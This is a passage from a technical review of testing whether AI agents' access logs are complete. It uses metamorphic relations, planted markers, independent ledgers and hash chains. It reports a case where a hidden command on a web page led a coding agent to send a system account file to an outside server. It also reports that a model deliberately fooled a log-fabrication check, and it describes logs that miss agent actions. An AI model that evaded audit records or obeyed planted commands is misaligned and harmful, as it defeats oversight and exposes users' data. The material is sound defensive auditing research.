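Decov relies on the debugger being correct. Its developers checked the debuggers' counts by hand for 100 programs and found no errors, which supports this assumption for simple programs compiled without optimisation. But debuggers do have faults. In *DTD* (2024), Lu, Liu and colleagues compared LLDB with GDB, the debugger that accompanies GCC, and found 13 bugs in LLVM's compiler and debugger and 5 in GCC and GDB. In one case, LLDB showed 0 for a variable whose value was 1,795,821.

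*Interactive Metamorphic Testing of Debuggers* (Tolksdorf, Lehmann and Pradel, 2019) describes the first metamorphic tests of debuggers, which did not need a second debugger. It tested the JavaScript debugger in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. A debugger's input is a program and a series of actions, such as setting a breakpoint or moving to the next line. The method changes both in ways that should have only predictable effects on the debugger's behaviour. For example, an extra breakpoint should make the program pause once more, but the program should still go through the same lines in the same order.

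A tester cannot prepare the whole follow-up session in advance, because the actions that make sense depend on where the program has paused. Each change and its expected effect are therefore determined while the debugger is running. Testing agents involves a similar difficulty, since an agent's next tool call often depends on what the last one returned.

The tests found eight previously unknown bugs in Chromium's debugger. The developers confirmed all eight and considered two serious enough to block a release. Of the warnings, 51% were correct and the rest were false alarms. Lu and colleagues point out that the test programs were only a few hundred lines long, so it is unclear how well the method would work on large ones. Pradel (2023) notes in *Metamorphic Testing of Developer Tools* that bugs in such tools can hide problems in the software people develop with them.

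A later tool called Devil found a fault that closely resembles an instruction-dependent gap. Devil compares moving through a program one line of source code at a time with moving through it one machine instruction at a time, in the same debugger. Moving by instruction gives more detail, but the program should still reach the same lines in the same order, with the same variable values. *Debugger Toolchain Validation via Cross-Level Debugging* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that paused at line 8 in GDB. The command to go to the next line should have paused it at line 9, which prints a message, but the program printed the message and ran to the end. When the testers moved forward one instruction at a time, GDB did stop at line 9.

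Line 9 ran both times, but the programmer saw it run with only one of the commands. In the notation used for agents, A(x) was the same and L(x) was different. GDB's developers confirmed and fixed the fault. In total, Devil led to 27 bug reports, of which developers confirmed 18 and fixed 12.

### Real programs and unstable counts

Cod, C2V and Decov used small programs, many of them artificial. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the profilers also failed on software that people use. Their tool, DebCovDiff, compares gcov and llvm-cov on packages from Debian, a widely used version of Linux. It examines line counts and two finer measures based on the outcomes of a program's conditions. They found 34 new bugs using 47 packages. Two made llvm-cov crash, and the other 32 produced wrong reports.

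The choice of test programs made a large difference. Of the 18 line-count bugs that DebCovDiff found with simple commands, 12 already existed in the versions that C2V tested. Zhang and colleagues then generated 300,000 programs with Csmith, the generator that C2V had used, and looked for the combinations of code that trigger these bugs. For 14 of the 18, none of the programs contained the combination, so more random tests of the same kind would probably not have helped. Code layout triggered some of the bugs. In one example, a two-line statement ran once, but gcov reported that its first line had run twice.

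Real software also behaves less predictably, so running a package twice on the same input can produce different counts even if the profiler is correct. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues ran simple commands 6 times and the packages' own tests, which vary more, 60 times. DebCovDiff then compared a count only if each profiler had reported the same number in every run. This filters out most false alarms caused by chance, but also any fault that appears in only some runs.

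Even after this filtering, most disagreements were not faults. Zhang and colleagues inspected 1,240 of them and attributed 256 to bugs. Another 954 came from differences in convention, such as which line gets the count when a statement spans several lines. The remaining 30 came from using two different compilers.

DebCovDiff also cannot detect that one profiler missed a line altogether, which is the kind of error that matters most for an access log. It compares two line counts only if neither is zero, so it can detect that a profiler counted a line twice instead of once. Its developers leave cases with a zero count to future work.

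### What carries over to agents

The harness that writes an agent's log is ordinary software, like a profiler, and programmers had used gcov and llvm-cov for years before anyone found these faults. Agent logs are newer and have had far less testing, so they probably contain similar faults. The evidence for the methods is fairly strong. Much of it comes from one group, since Yibiao Yang is the first author of the papers on C2V, Cod, Decov and Devil, but the tools' developers confirmed the bugs, and other groups found more.

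Checking one log under two wordings corresponds to what Cod does. The results for profilers and debuggers suggest that this can find real faults, but bug 45166 shows why it is not enough. An independent record of the run, such as the file server's log, corresponds to the debugger. The two records would first need a common definition of an access. If only one of them includes files that the agent merely came across in a search, they will often differ without either being wrong, as the two profilers did.

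DebCovDiff's results also suggest that testers should include requests from real work, which have odd layouts and mixed instructions. Rewordings from a template may miss the combinations that cause errors, as Csmith's programs did.

The analogy is weakest where chance is involved. Cod and Decov require programs that behave identically every time, and Devil also excludes programs that do several things at once, but agents are less predictable. Suppose a tester applied Cod's idea to the document assistant by deleting a file that the log listed as unread and repeating the request. If the assistant then opened another file, the log might have been wrong about the deleted file, or the assistant might have made a different choice.

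DebCovDiff's solution does not transfer well either. In the earlier example, the assistant's log omitted the contract in 60 of 100 runs when the employee asked for a table. If a tester repeated that request six times and kept the result only when all six runs agreed, the probability of keeping it would be 0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶, or about 5%. The tester would usually discard the evidence of a serious fault as noise, and with 60 repetitions would almost certainly do so. Comparing omission rates instead takes many more runs than testing a profiler, and each run is slower and more expensive.

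People who test profilers can also investigate a violation by reading the program and working out which lines must have run, as with lines 13 and 14 of bug 45166. Testers can't work out from an employee's question what an assistant must have done. Gcov and llvm-cov are open-source, so their developers could discuss the causes of the bugs in public, whereas Microsoft never published the cause of Copilot's missing entries. An outside tester who finds that two of an agent's logs disagree may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent acted differently or its actions were recorded differently.

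## Which relations should hold between requests, actions and access records?

The most obvious relation for an agent's log is that rewording a request should not change the access record. If x′ asks for the same work as x, then

L(x′) = L(x).

A tester needs only the two logs to check this relation, so any customer who can read an assistant's audit log can do it. The check would have exposed the fault in Copilot's audit records, given a suitable pair of requests. But it raises a false alarm whenever the agent reads different files for the two requests, and it misses any file that the log leaves out both times. Better relations also use what the agent did or what its answer contains.

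### Requiring identical records

Suppose an employee asks the document assistant whether the company can afford to renew its supplier contract. The employee asks for a brief answer in the source request and a detailed one in the follow-up. The table shows four possible results.

| What happens | Accesses made for x; for x′ | Accesses recorded for x; for x′ | L(x) = L(x′)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the log changes | contract; contract | contract; none | no |
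| Only the reading changes | contract; contract and budget | contract; contract and budget | no |
| The log misses the same file twice | contract and salary list; contract and salary list | contract; contract | yes |
| The reading changes and the log misses it | contract; contract and budget | contract; contract | yes |

The relation works as intended when the agent reads the same files in both runs but the logs differ. If the agent reads different files and both logs record this accurately, the alarm is false. Agents often choose different files for reasons unrelated to logging, so a tester could spend a lot of time on false alarms.

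If the log omits the salary list under both wordings (a common omission), its two records match. They also match if the detailed request makes the assistant open the budget as well and the log omits that. In the second case, the omission rate is 0 for the brief request and 1/2 for the detailed one, so the relation fails to detect the kind of gap it was meant to find.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses "action metamorphic relations", which require two wordings of a task to lead to the same end state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger, but let the agent take different steps to get there. This suits bookings and orders, but reading a file usually changes nothing. An assistant that answers from the contract alone leaves the company's files in the same state as one that also looks through the salary list, so a relation for access records has to consider the accesses themselves.

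### The conditional relation

The false alarms disappear if the tester compares records only when the agent accessed the same files:

if A(x) = A(x′), then L(x) = L(x′).

This conditional relation correctly fails when only the log changes. It doesn't apply when the reading changes, whether or not the log is accurate.

This relation's condition is unusual for a metamorphic relation because it concerns what happened during the runs, which the tester cannot know from the requests. A broader definition than the usual one allows such a condition. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from research on language software, and only seven of them need the broader definition. One of the seven builds a new question from an earlier question and the program's answer to it.

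The conditional relation holds for every pair of requests exactly when the log depends only on the accesses, so that some function g gives

L(x) = g(A(x)) for every request x.

If the log is accurate, g(A) = A. But the relation tests only whether wording affects the log, so it also holds if g removes the salary list from every record.

Because agents and logs may both vary by chance, the tester should compare frequencies among runs with the same accesses:

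P(L | A, x) = P(L | A, x′).

Among runs with the same accesses, the wording of the request should not change the probability of any particular record. Suppose a tester runs each of two differently worded requests 100 times. With the first wording, the assistant opens only the contract in 80 runs, and the log lists it in all 80. With the second, the assistant opens only the contract in 50 runs, and the log omits it in 30 of them. The omission rates to compare are 0% and 60%. The 70 runs in which the assistant opened something else belong in separate comparisons.

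The conditional relation also helps to find the cause of a gap. Suppose the log never lists the budget, and asking for more detail makes the assistant open the budget more often. The overall omission rate then rises with the detailed wording, although the logging code treats both requests alike. The conditional relation still holds, so the developer can look for a fault in how the harness logs the budget rather than in how it handles detailed requests.

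A tester who has a full and reliable list of the accesses in both runs can check L(x) = A(x) for each run, which is simpler than using the conditional relation and catches more. The relation is useful when the tester lacks such a list but can still establish that both runs accessed the same files. For example, if a test account contains a single file and both answers quote from it, the assistant must have read that file both times. Observing A(x) in general is harder and requires evidence from outside the log.

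### Why comparing logs cannot reveal a common omission

Two different histories could produce identical logs for the same pair of runs. In one, the assistant opened only the contract under both wordings. In the other, it also opened the salary list both times, but the logs left this out.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no method of reading such logs can tell the histories apart. A rule for judging claims is sound if it accepts only true claims and rejects only false ones. The claim that the log lists every file the assistant opened is true in the first history and false in the second. A rule that reads only the logs must give the same verdict in both cases because it receives the same information. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the second history and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

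More rewordings don't help, because a thousand pairs of logs without the salary list are still consistent with both histories. Digital signatures don't help either, because they show only that nobody has changed the entries since the harness signed them. Zhao derives the general result that if an agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound rule that relies on those records can confirm that the agent complied.

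Zhao's model assumes that the agent's records may omit actions but never invent them. The argument from two histories applies equally to a common fabrication, in which the log lists the budget every time although the assistant never opens it.

Tests for false statements by language models have the same weakness. They look for contradictions between a model's answers to different wordings of a question, so they miss a mistake that the model confidently repeats in every answer, as Zheng and colleagues point out. A set of tests for access records therefore needs at least one relation that uses something besides the logs, such as the text of the agent's answer or the tester's knowledge of which files a request requires.

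### What existing studies have compared

No published study appears to have tested agents' access records with metamorphic relations. The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers research up to April 2026. The agent studies it describes compare end states, the efficiency of robots' plans and the behaviour of AI browser extensions, among other things. The more recent *MetaSpace* (2026) tests how agents that move through a physical or simulated space perceive positions and movement.

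*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) compares answers and reasoning. It tested seven language models on 19 science problems, each in eight versions. One version was an unchanged repeat, which measured how much the results varied by chance. Another, which added contrasts with other scenarios, served as a control because it did not strictly preserve the meaning. Both are useful for testing access records. A tester needs the repeat to tell a wording effect from chance, and the control to catch a log that never changes, which would otherwise look perfect.

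Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested systems closer to the document assistant in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*. They gave four document-processing systems the same content in four file formats and compared the decisions, the evidence cited for them and their stability over repeated runs. In more than a third of the cases where the evidence changed significantly, the decision stayed the same, so comparing only the final decisions would have missed these cases. But they varied the format of the document, not of the request, and took the evidence from the systems' responses, not from access logs.

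In the closest study of records, Dai and colleagues compared what harnesses recorded with a separate ledger of the same runs. They varied the harness, the model and the task, but their main experiments did not test different wordings of one task.

The following catalogue therefore combines existing parts, but nobody has yet tried them as a set on real access logs. Many of the changes to requests come from collections by Cho and colleagues and by Gupta, which include paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, changing the order of facts or instructions, and splitting or merging requests. Cho and colleagues kept the instruction to the model fixed and changed only the text it had to work on. Testing for instruction-dependent gaps is harder because it requires changing the instruction, and a small change can alter the job.

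### A catalogue of relations

The follow-up request changes only the **form of the answer**, for example by asking for a table instead of a sentence. If the accesses are the same, then L(x′) = L(x). This relation catches logging code that works from the finished answer, like the harness that copies file names from a list of references. It assumes that the new form needs no extra files, which is safer to assume when the layout changes than when the length does.

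**Language and order.** The follow-up translates the request or mentions the same items in a different order. Again, L(x′) = L(x) if the accesses are the same. A translation can expose a harness that finds file names by looking for an English word such as "source" before them. Reordering the items can expose a log that keeps only the latest entry. The relation assumes that the translation asks for the same work. If the company keeps the contract in both English and French, a French request may lead the assistant to the French copy, so the test files should exist in one language only.

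**Together or apart.** Let x and z be two requests, and let x + z be a single message that makes both. If the agent accesses the same files either way, the records should add up:

L(x + z) = L(x) ∪ L(z).

Cho and colleagues list a similar relation for language software, in which the output for two combined sentences must be the union of the outputs for each. Applied to access records, this relation can catch logs that have a length limit or record only the first of several tool calls. An entry missing from the combined run's log suggests an omission in that run, while an extra entry suggests an omission in a separate run or a fabrication in the combined one. The separate requests need new conversations, because otherwise the assistant may answer the second from text it has already read, without opening anything.

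Dai and colleagues found that what SWE-agent, a harness that runs language models on programming tasks, records depends on how many tool calls arrive at once. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. A rejected call opens no file, so a log of completed accesses would still be accurate, but a log that is supposed to include attempted accesses would have a gap. Combining two requests is a natural way to make a model send several calls together.

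**No file needed.** Some requests, such as a percentage calculation, need no file. If z is such a request and the agent opens nothing, then

L(z) = ∅, and L(x + z) = L(x) for any other request x.

The empty set here means the record lists no files, though the log may still show that a conversation took place. This relation detects fabrications, for example when a harness fails to clear its list of files after the previous request. The equation L(z) = ∅ is an ordinary assertion about one run, and the second equation turns it into a comparison between runs.

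**Direct or delegated work.** An agent can pass part of a task to a second agent. Let L₁ and L₂ be the records of the two agents when they share the work, and L the record when the first agent does everything itself. If the accesses are the same, then

L(x) = L₁(x′) ∪ L₂(x′).

The relation catches accesses that are missing from the logs because neither harness treats the second agent's work as its own. It assumes that the tester can find both records and match them to the same task, which is often difficult. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent started the task. The file name in such a record may be right even though an auditor can't connect it to the employee who made the request.

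Agents that work at the same time can also interfere with each other's logging. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when two processes wrote to one log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and when eight processes did, 31.32% disappeared.

**Control requests.** A log that is always empty satisfies every relation so far. To rule this out, the tester can add a request that clearly requires another file, and check that

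if A(x) ≠ A(x′), then L(x) ≠ L(x′).

For example, the source request could be for the contract's payment dates, and the follow-up for those dates and the highest salary. If both records list only the contract, the log has omitted the salary list. The control can expose a common omission like this only because the tester knows, from outside the logs, that the second answer required another file. It still doesn't detect a log that consistently swaps the names of the budget and the salary list, because different accesses always give different records even though those records are wrong.

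**Markers.** A marker is a unique string that the tester plants in a file. If m is the marker in file d, then

if the answer to x contains m, then L(x) contains "read, d".

A marker of ten random capital letters and digits in a file has 36¹⁰ possible values, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so the assistant will not produce the right one by guessing. If the marker appears in an answer and the log doesn't list the file, the log is missing an access. This check works even if the log omits the access for every wording of the request. It also catches swapped file names, because the marker identifies the file.

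*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) similarly uses marked documents to investigate whether AI companies train their models on customers' private files. Auditors upload the documents to test accounts, ask questions that match them, and check the answers for details that appear only in those documents. Finding these details confirms that the service retrieved the right document.

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) places random strings as markers in the text that a system retrieves for a model, to detect leaks from the underlying collection of documents. The strings are unrelated to the task, so a normal answer is unlikely to contain them. A tester of access records, by contrast, wants the marker to appear in a normal answer and should make it something the user can ask for, such as the contract's reference number. Even then, a missing marker doesn't prove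 that the file went unread, because an assistant can read a file without quoting it.

A marker can also reach the answer from another source, such as an earlier conversation or a copy of the file. The tester can rule out most of these sources by changing the marker from m to m′ and repeating the request in a new conversation. If the first answer contains m and the second contains m′, the assistant must have obtained the file's content again, and both records should list the file. This is a metamorphic relation in the strict sense, unlike the simple marker check, which needs only one run.

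The next table applies all seven relations to the document assistant. Except in the last two rows, each row has a different fault.

| Requests | Accesses made | Accesses recorded | Relation that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment dates in a sentence; in a table | contract; contract | contract; none | form of the answer |
| compare contract and budget; compare budget and contract | both files; both files | budget; contract | language and order |
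| payment dates; total budget; both in one message | contract; budget; both files | contract; budget; contract | together or apart |
| 15% of 2,400 | none | contract | no file needed |
| summarise the contract; have a second agent summarise it | contract; contract | contract; none | direct or delegated work |
| payment dates; payment dates and highest salary | contract; contract and salary list | contract; contract | control request |
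| staff code of the best-paid employee in a sentence; in a table | salary list; salary list | none; none | marker |

The last two rows show the same fault, a log that always omits the salary list. Changing the form of the answer doesn't reveal the fault, because both records are empty and therefore match. If the staff code is a marker, either run alone is enough to reveal it.

### What it means for two records to be equal

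Two raw logs are never identical, since every entry has its own timestamp and usually a run number. Before comparing them, the tester has to decide which differences matter. If L(x) is treated as a set of actions and files, the comparison ignores timestamps, order and repetition.

*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, uses a stricter definition. It represents a run as a sequence of calls, each with the tool's name, arguments, result and position, so reading the contract before the budget differs from reading the budget first. *TIER* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, gives equal credit to different orders of independent steps and to different tools that do the same job. This looser approach suits an auditor who wants to know which files an employee reached through the assistant. Order matters for other questions, such as whether the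 assistant opened the salary list before or after a manager approved it.

Treating repeated reads as one avoids false alarms when an assistant opens a file twice in one run and once in another, but it also makes a log with one entry for three reads look complete. Dai and colleagues met this trade-off in their check for fabrications, which originally accepted any text in the record that also appeared somewhere in the separate ledger. A language model trying to deceive the check copied genuine sentences from the record and added them again, and all 35 such attempts succeeded. They then allowed each ledger entry to support only one entry in the record. The model failed in all 50 attempts of the next round, but the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, compared with none before. A set, which ignores repeats, is usually the better choice for file reads, but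 the number matters for emails and payments because a second payment is a separate event.

One log may identify the contract by its location and another by a web link or an internal number. Entries can also differ in scope. In the model used by Nian and colleagues, one entry may describe several steps, so a single line about three files in a folder can be equivalent to three separate lines. The tester should first translate such entries into a common form.

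Which other fields to compare depends on the purpose of the test. Comparing only the action and the file will miss a log that attributes delegated work to the wrong employee, but comparing every field will make harmless differences in software versions look like faults.

These choices can decide the result, so the tester should make them before seeing the logs. Zhao likewise requires that the policy, the period, the records and the decision rule be fixed in advance for claims about agents. For example, the comparison used by Dai and colleagues exempts some text that a harness legitimately writes itself. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in one set of runs. After they added exemptions based on those records, it flagged one. The added exemptions may well be justified, but the fall from 37 to 1 isn't independent evidence that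 the comparison rarely raises false alarms.

### What counts as access

So far, an access has meant that the assistant opened a file. Many assistants instead rely on a separate program that goes through the company's files in advance and stores their text in a search index, divided into short passages. When an employee asks a question, the harness searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the conversation. The assistant can then report the highest salary without opening the salary list. The file server's log shows only that the indexing program opened the list earlier.

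If access means opening a file, A(x) is empty in this example and a log without the salary list is accurate. That definition is of little use to a company that wants to know who saw its salaries. If access instead includes every file the search considered, almost every request would count as an access to almost every indexed file, and the log would be useless for finding the few accesses that matter.

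A third possibility is to count only files that influenced the answer. This may be closest to what people mean when they ask what an assistant used, but an ordinary log can't show which files those were. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace shows what each step did, not what it relied on. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar point about information barriers, rules that keep one part of an organisation from using another part's information. A bare log of actions can't show whether a barrier held, because it doesn't record which outputs came from which sources.

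The most practical definition is that an agent accesses a file when any of the file's content, including passages from an index, enters the text that the harness sends to the model. This matches what a marker can detect. The harness can record it without having to infer what influenced the model, provided that the index keeps the source file's name with each passage. The definition includes files whose content the user never saw, because the model may ignore a passage. That is a drawback for a company worried about lawsuits, but leaving such files out would be worse for an auditor, because an employee could get the model to reveal the passage by asking a further question.

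An index may also contain an old version of a file. If the tester changes the contract's marker from m to m′ and the next answer still contains m, the passage may have come from an outdated index. The two-marker test therefore needs to wait until the index contains the new text. The record should list the contract even if the model received an old version, and ideally it should identify that version.

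In a conversation, a harness usually sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new one. If the employee asks a second question about the contract, the contract's text may reach the model again without a new search or file access. A log could reasonably record this as a continued access or a new one. Starting a new conversation for every test run avoids the ambiguity.

The definition also affects the test that uses a request needing no file. Some harnesses search the index before every answer, so even a request to calculate a percentage could bring a passage from the contract into the conversation, and a log entry for the contract would then be correct. Before calling such an entry a fabrication, the tester has to turn the search off or repeat the request from an account that has no files.

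## How can a missing record be told from a changed action?

When two logs differ, either the agent opened different files or the log recorded the same accesses differently. The conditional relation requires the records to match only where the accesses match, so a tester needs evidence of what the agent accessed to apply it. That evidence has to come from an independent record, an account of the run written by something that neither the agent nor its harness controls. Possible sources are the traffic between the harness and the model, the service that stores the files, and the operating system.

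### One pair of logs, several explanations

Suppose a tester asks the document assistant to give the supplier contract's payment dates, 100 times as a sentence and 100 times as a table. The log lists the contract in all 100 sentence runs but in only 40 table runs. The log may have lost the other 60 entries, or the assistant may have found the dates in the budget and never opened the contract in those runs.

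For a single file, and a log that invents nothing, the quantities are related by

p_L = p_A (1 − o),

where p_L is the share of runs in which the log lists the file, p_A is the share in which the agent opened it, and o is the omission rate. The log gives only p_L, which is 0.4 for the table request. Many combinations of p_A and o produce that number.

| Table runs in which the assistant opened the contract | Table runs in which the log lists it | Omission rate | What the table request changed |
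|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | only the reading |
| 100 | 40 | 0.6 | only the recording |
| 80 | 40 | 0.5 | both |

Write I(x) for the accesses listed in an independent record of the run on request x. If that record is accurate, three comparisons separate the explanations:

- I(x) \ L(x) contains the omissions;
- L(x) \ I(x) contains the fabrications;
- any difference between I(x) and I(x′) is a change in what the agent did.

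Decov made the same kind of comparison between a profiler and a debugger. The comparisons for omissions and fabrications need only one run, so they also reveal omissions that the logs share, which comparing logs with each other cannot do. Rewording is still useful because it supplies the requests to test. An auditor who compared the two records only for requests answered in sentences would have found nothing wrong with this assistant.

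Nian and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity for whole stages of a run, such as a human approval. If the log contains no approval, the agent may never have asked for one, or the harness may have failed to log it. They suggest that logs may need entries marking the start and end of each stage. These entries would reveal a stage that began but never finished, but not one that the harness skipped.

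### Where an independent record can come from

A harness has to exchange messages with the model, so a tester can place a proxy between them to pass the messages on and keep copies. When the document assistant reads the contract, the contract's text appears in the next message to the model, and the proxy copies it. This counts as access under the earlier definition, which includes any content that reaches the model. The text may arrive without a file name, so the tester needs a marker in each test file to identify where the text came from.

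The proxy's copy is weaker evidence for actions that change something. A request in a reply to send an email doesn't prove that the harness sent it. The service that carries out an action has better evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that decides to open a support ticket. The harness logs that it has sent the request, and the ticket service creates ticket 8421, but the harness crashes before it can log the result. The ticket service's records show that the ticket exists, but the harness's log doesn't, and a retry could create a duplicate.

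For file reads, the corresponding service is the file server. Its log has exact file names, but it may list every read under the assistant's shared account, which makes it hard to match reads to requests when many employees use the assistant at once. A tester can avoid this by using a separate test account and running one request at a time. The log still won't show content that the assistant got from an index or a cached copy.

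The operating system can record actions that bypass the agent's normal tools. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe *AgentSight*, a monitor based on eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One of AgentSight's programs copies the messages between the harness and the model from the encryption software, which handles them in readable form. Another records kernel events, such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to another computer. It follows every program the agent starts, and every program that those programs start. If the agent runs a script that opens the salary list, the harness may log only "ran a script", but the kernel events show that the script opened the file.

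AgentSight then has to match those events to the model's replies. It uses records of which program started which, the time between a reply and an event (within 100 to 500 milliseconds), and shared details such as file names. These are good clues but not proof. If one process served two employees at the same moment, AgentSight could attach a file access to the wrong request.

In one trial, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command. The agent read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from the page visit to the transfer, as 521 events, which it merged into 37. On three ordinary coding tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. These results show that kernel-level recording is practical. The evaluation consists of these timings and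 three case studies, so it does not measure the share of accesses that AgentSight misses.

| Source of the record | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| traffic between harness and model | content that reached the model; tool calls the model requested | whether the harness carried out a call; file names |
| service that holds the data | files delivered; changes made | which employee or request caused an access; copies held elsewhere |
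| operating system | local files opened; programs started, including by scripts | the purpose of an access; which file came over a network connection |

The last entry in the table matters for office assistants because their files are usually on another company's servers, so the kernel of the assistant's machine records a connection to the file service but not the file's name. Customers of a cloud assistant also can't install anything on that machine. They may have only the data service's log and their own markers. Copilot's reads left no separate file-access event, so in that case even the data service's log was missing.

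The independence of kernel-level records also depends on where they are kept. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a design for agents on scientific computing clusters. The design collects system calls in each machine's kernel and sends them to a central verifier, which maintains the ledger for the whole cluster.

### Comparing a harness's record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues ran the most thorough test of an independent record. They first audited sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, to see whether each kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three had an append-only log, which lets software add entries but not change old ones, but the framework itself wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite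 a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found that none met the standard.

Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software problems. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they ran on three of the harnesses.

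During each run, separate software kept a ledger outside the harness. It logged every request the harness sent to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. A script then divided the harness's record into units, each consisting of a piece of the agent's text, the details of one tool call or the output of one tool, and compared them with the ledger. Units found only in the ledger were omissions, and units found only in the record were fabrications or the new versions of rewritten entries. Each record format needed its own rule for finding the units, which took 15 to 26 lines of code, and some needed exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds itself.

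To measure how well this worked, Dai and colleagues took genuine records and removed, changed or added one unit in a copy of each. They also gave altered and unaltered copies to three language models and a panel of people, and asked them to judge from each record whether anyone had altered it.

| Who or what checked the records | Altered records reported | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
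| ledger comparison, on records not used to write the unit rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| ledger comparison, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| the same rules on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| best language model, without the ledger | 56 of 115 | 6 of 115 |
| people, by majority of three, without the ledger | 42 of 115 | 11 of 115 |

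The second row is the strongest evidence because nobody could adjust the rules to suit the records, whereas the first row's rules were adjusted through later exemptions. The zeros could still have meant that the rules were too loose to flag anything. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the script flagged all 199.

The readers judged a different set of 115 records, so their rows are not directly comparable with the first. The gap is still large on the readers' own set, where the ledger comparison reported 98 alterations, though its rules were written using those records and it could compare each copy with the original. Another model noticed 85% of the altered copies, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones.

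Readers had particular trouble with omissions. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues asked two models whether a record was a faithful account of its run. One called 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could tell an incomplete record from a complete one. A fabricated sentence was much easier to notice because it described a test run for which the record contained no output, whereas an omission that leaves an orderly record gives a reader no such clue.

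These results come from short programming tasks in a sandbox run by one team, and a script made the alterations. An office assistant that searches thousands of documents would produce messier records. But the only part of the method specific to programming is the set of rules for each format.

### A gap that nobody planted

This comparison exposed the SWE-agent fault described earlier, in which SWE-agent refuses a reply with several tool calls and saves no trace of it. GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls in its 28 runs with SWE-agent, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the records of 19 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, and in 14 it had added an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The other two cases remain unexplained.

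In this fault, whether an entry appears depends on the form of a message, as it did with Copilot, but here the message came from the model rather than the user. The choice of model made a large difference, even with the same harness. By a stricter count, applied to all three sets, 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records with Claude Sonnet 5 would have misled a reader, compared with 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. A tester could check whether wording has a similar effect by giving SWE-agent the same task in different words.

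SWE-agent's records also show how a tester with only logs could reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model sends four calls in each of two runs, but in the first run SWE-agent refuses three of them and does not log them. The ledger would show four calls in both runs, but a tester who saw only the logs could conclude that the model tried fewer things in the first. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried to open the salary list would count the unlogged attempts as omissions.

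Such faults were rare in the other harnesses. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in those 33 records distinguished them from the rest.

### Why a sealed log can be incomplete

Developers often protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

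hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. Suppose the document assistant's log has entries for the contract, the salary list and the budget. If someone later deletes the salary list, the fingerprint stored with the budget no longer matches, because the software calculated it from a chain that included the salary list.

If the harness never writes an entry for the salary list, it calculates h₁ from the contract and h₂ from h₁ and the budget, so every fingerprint matches. The chain proves that the log still contains what the harness wrote, but the harness recorded only two of the three accesses. A digital signature adds proof of who wrote the entries, but it cannot reveal the missing one either.

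Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, after adding a hash chain to it. In 14 runs, they made aider leave one of the model's replies out of its record. In another 14, they made it add a claim that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 false records, but the comparison with the ledger reported every one.

Designers of tamper-evident logs acknowledge this limit. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) chain each log entry to the previous one and regularly publish a fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain. In their tests, this exposed every edited, deleted or reordered entry without false alarms. But they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since the recorder protects only the events that reach it. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the harness write a chained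 record whenever information moves between the model's context, its memory and the outside world. This captures more than a list of tool calls, but they assume that nobody has compromised the harness, and they leave open what happens if an attacker steers the agent to a route without logging.

A harness can write an incomplete record by mistake, as the Copilot and SWE-agent faults show. Nian and colleagues propose a four-level scale of evidence integrity, on which digitally signed entries reach the highest level. A signed log with no entry for any file could therefore reach that level and still have an action coverage rate of zero.

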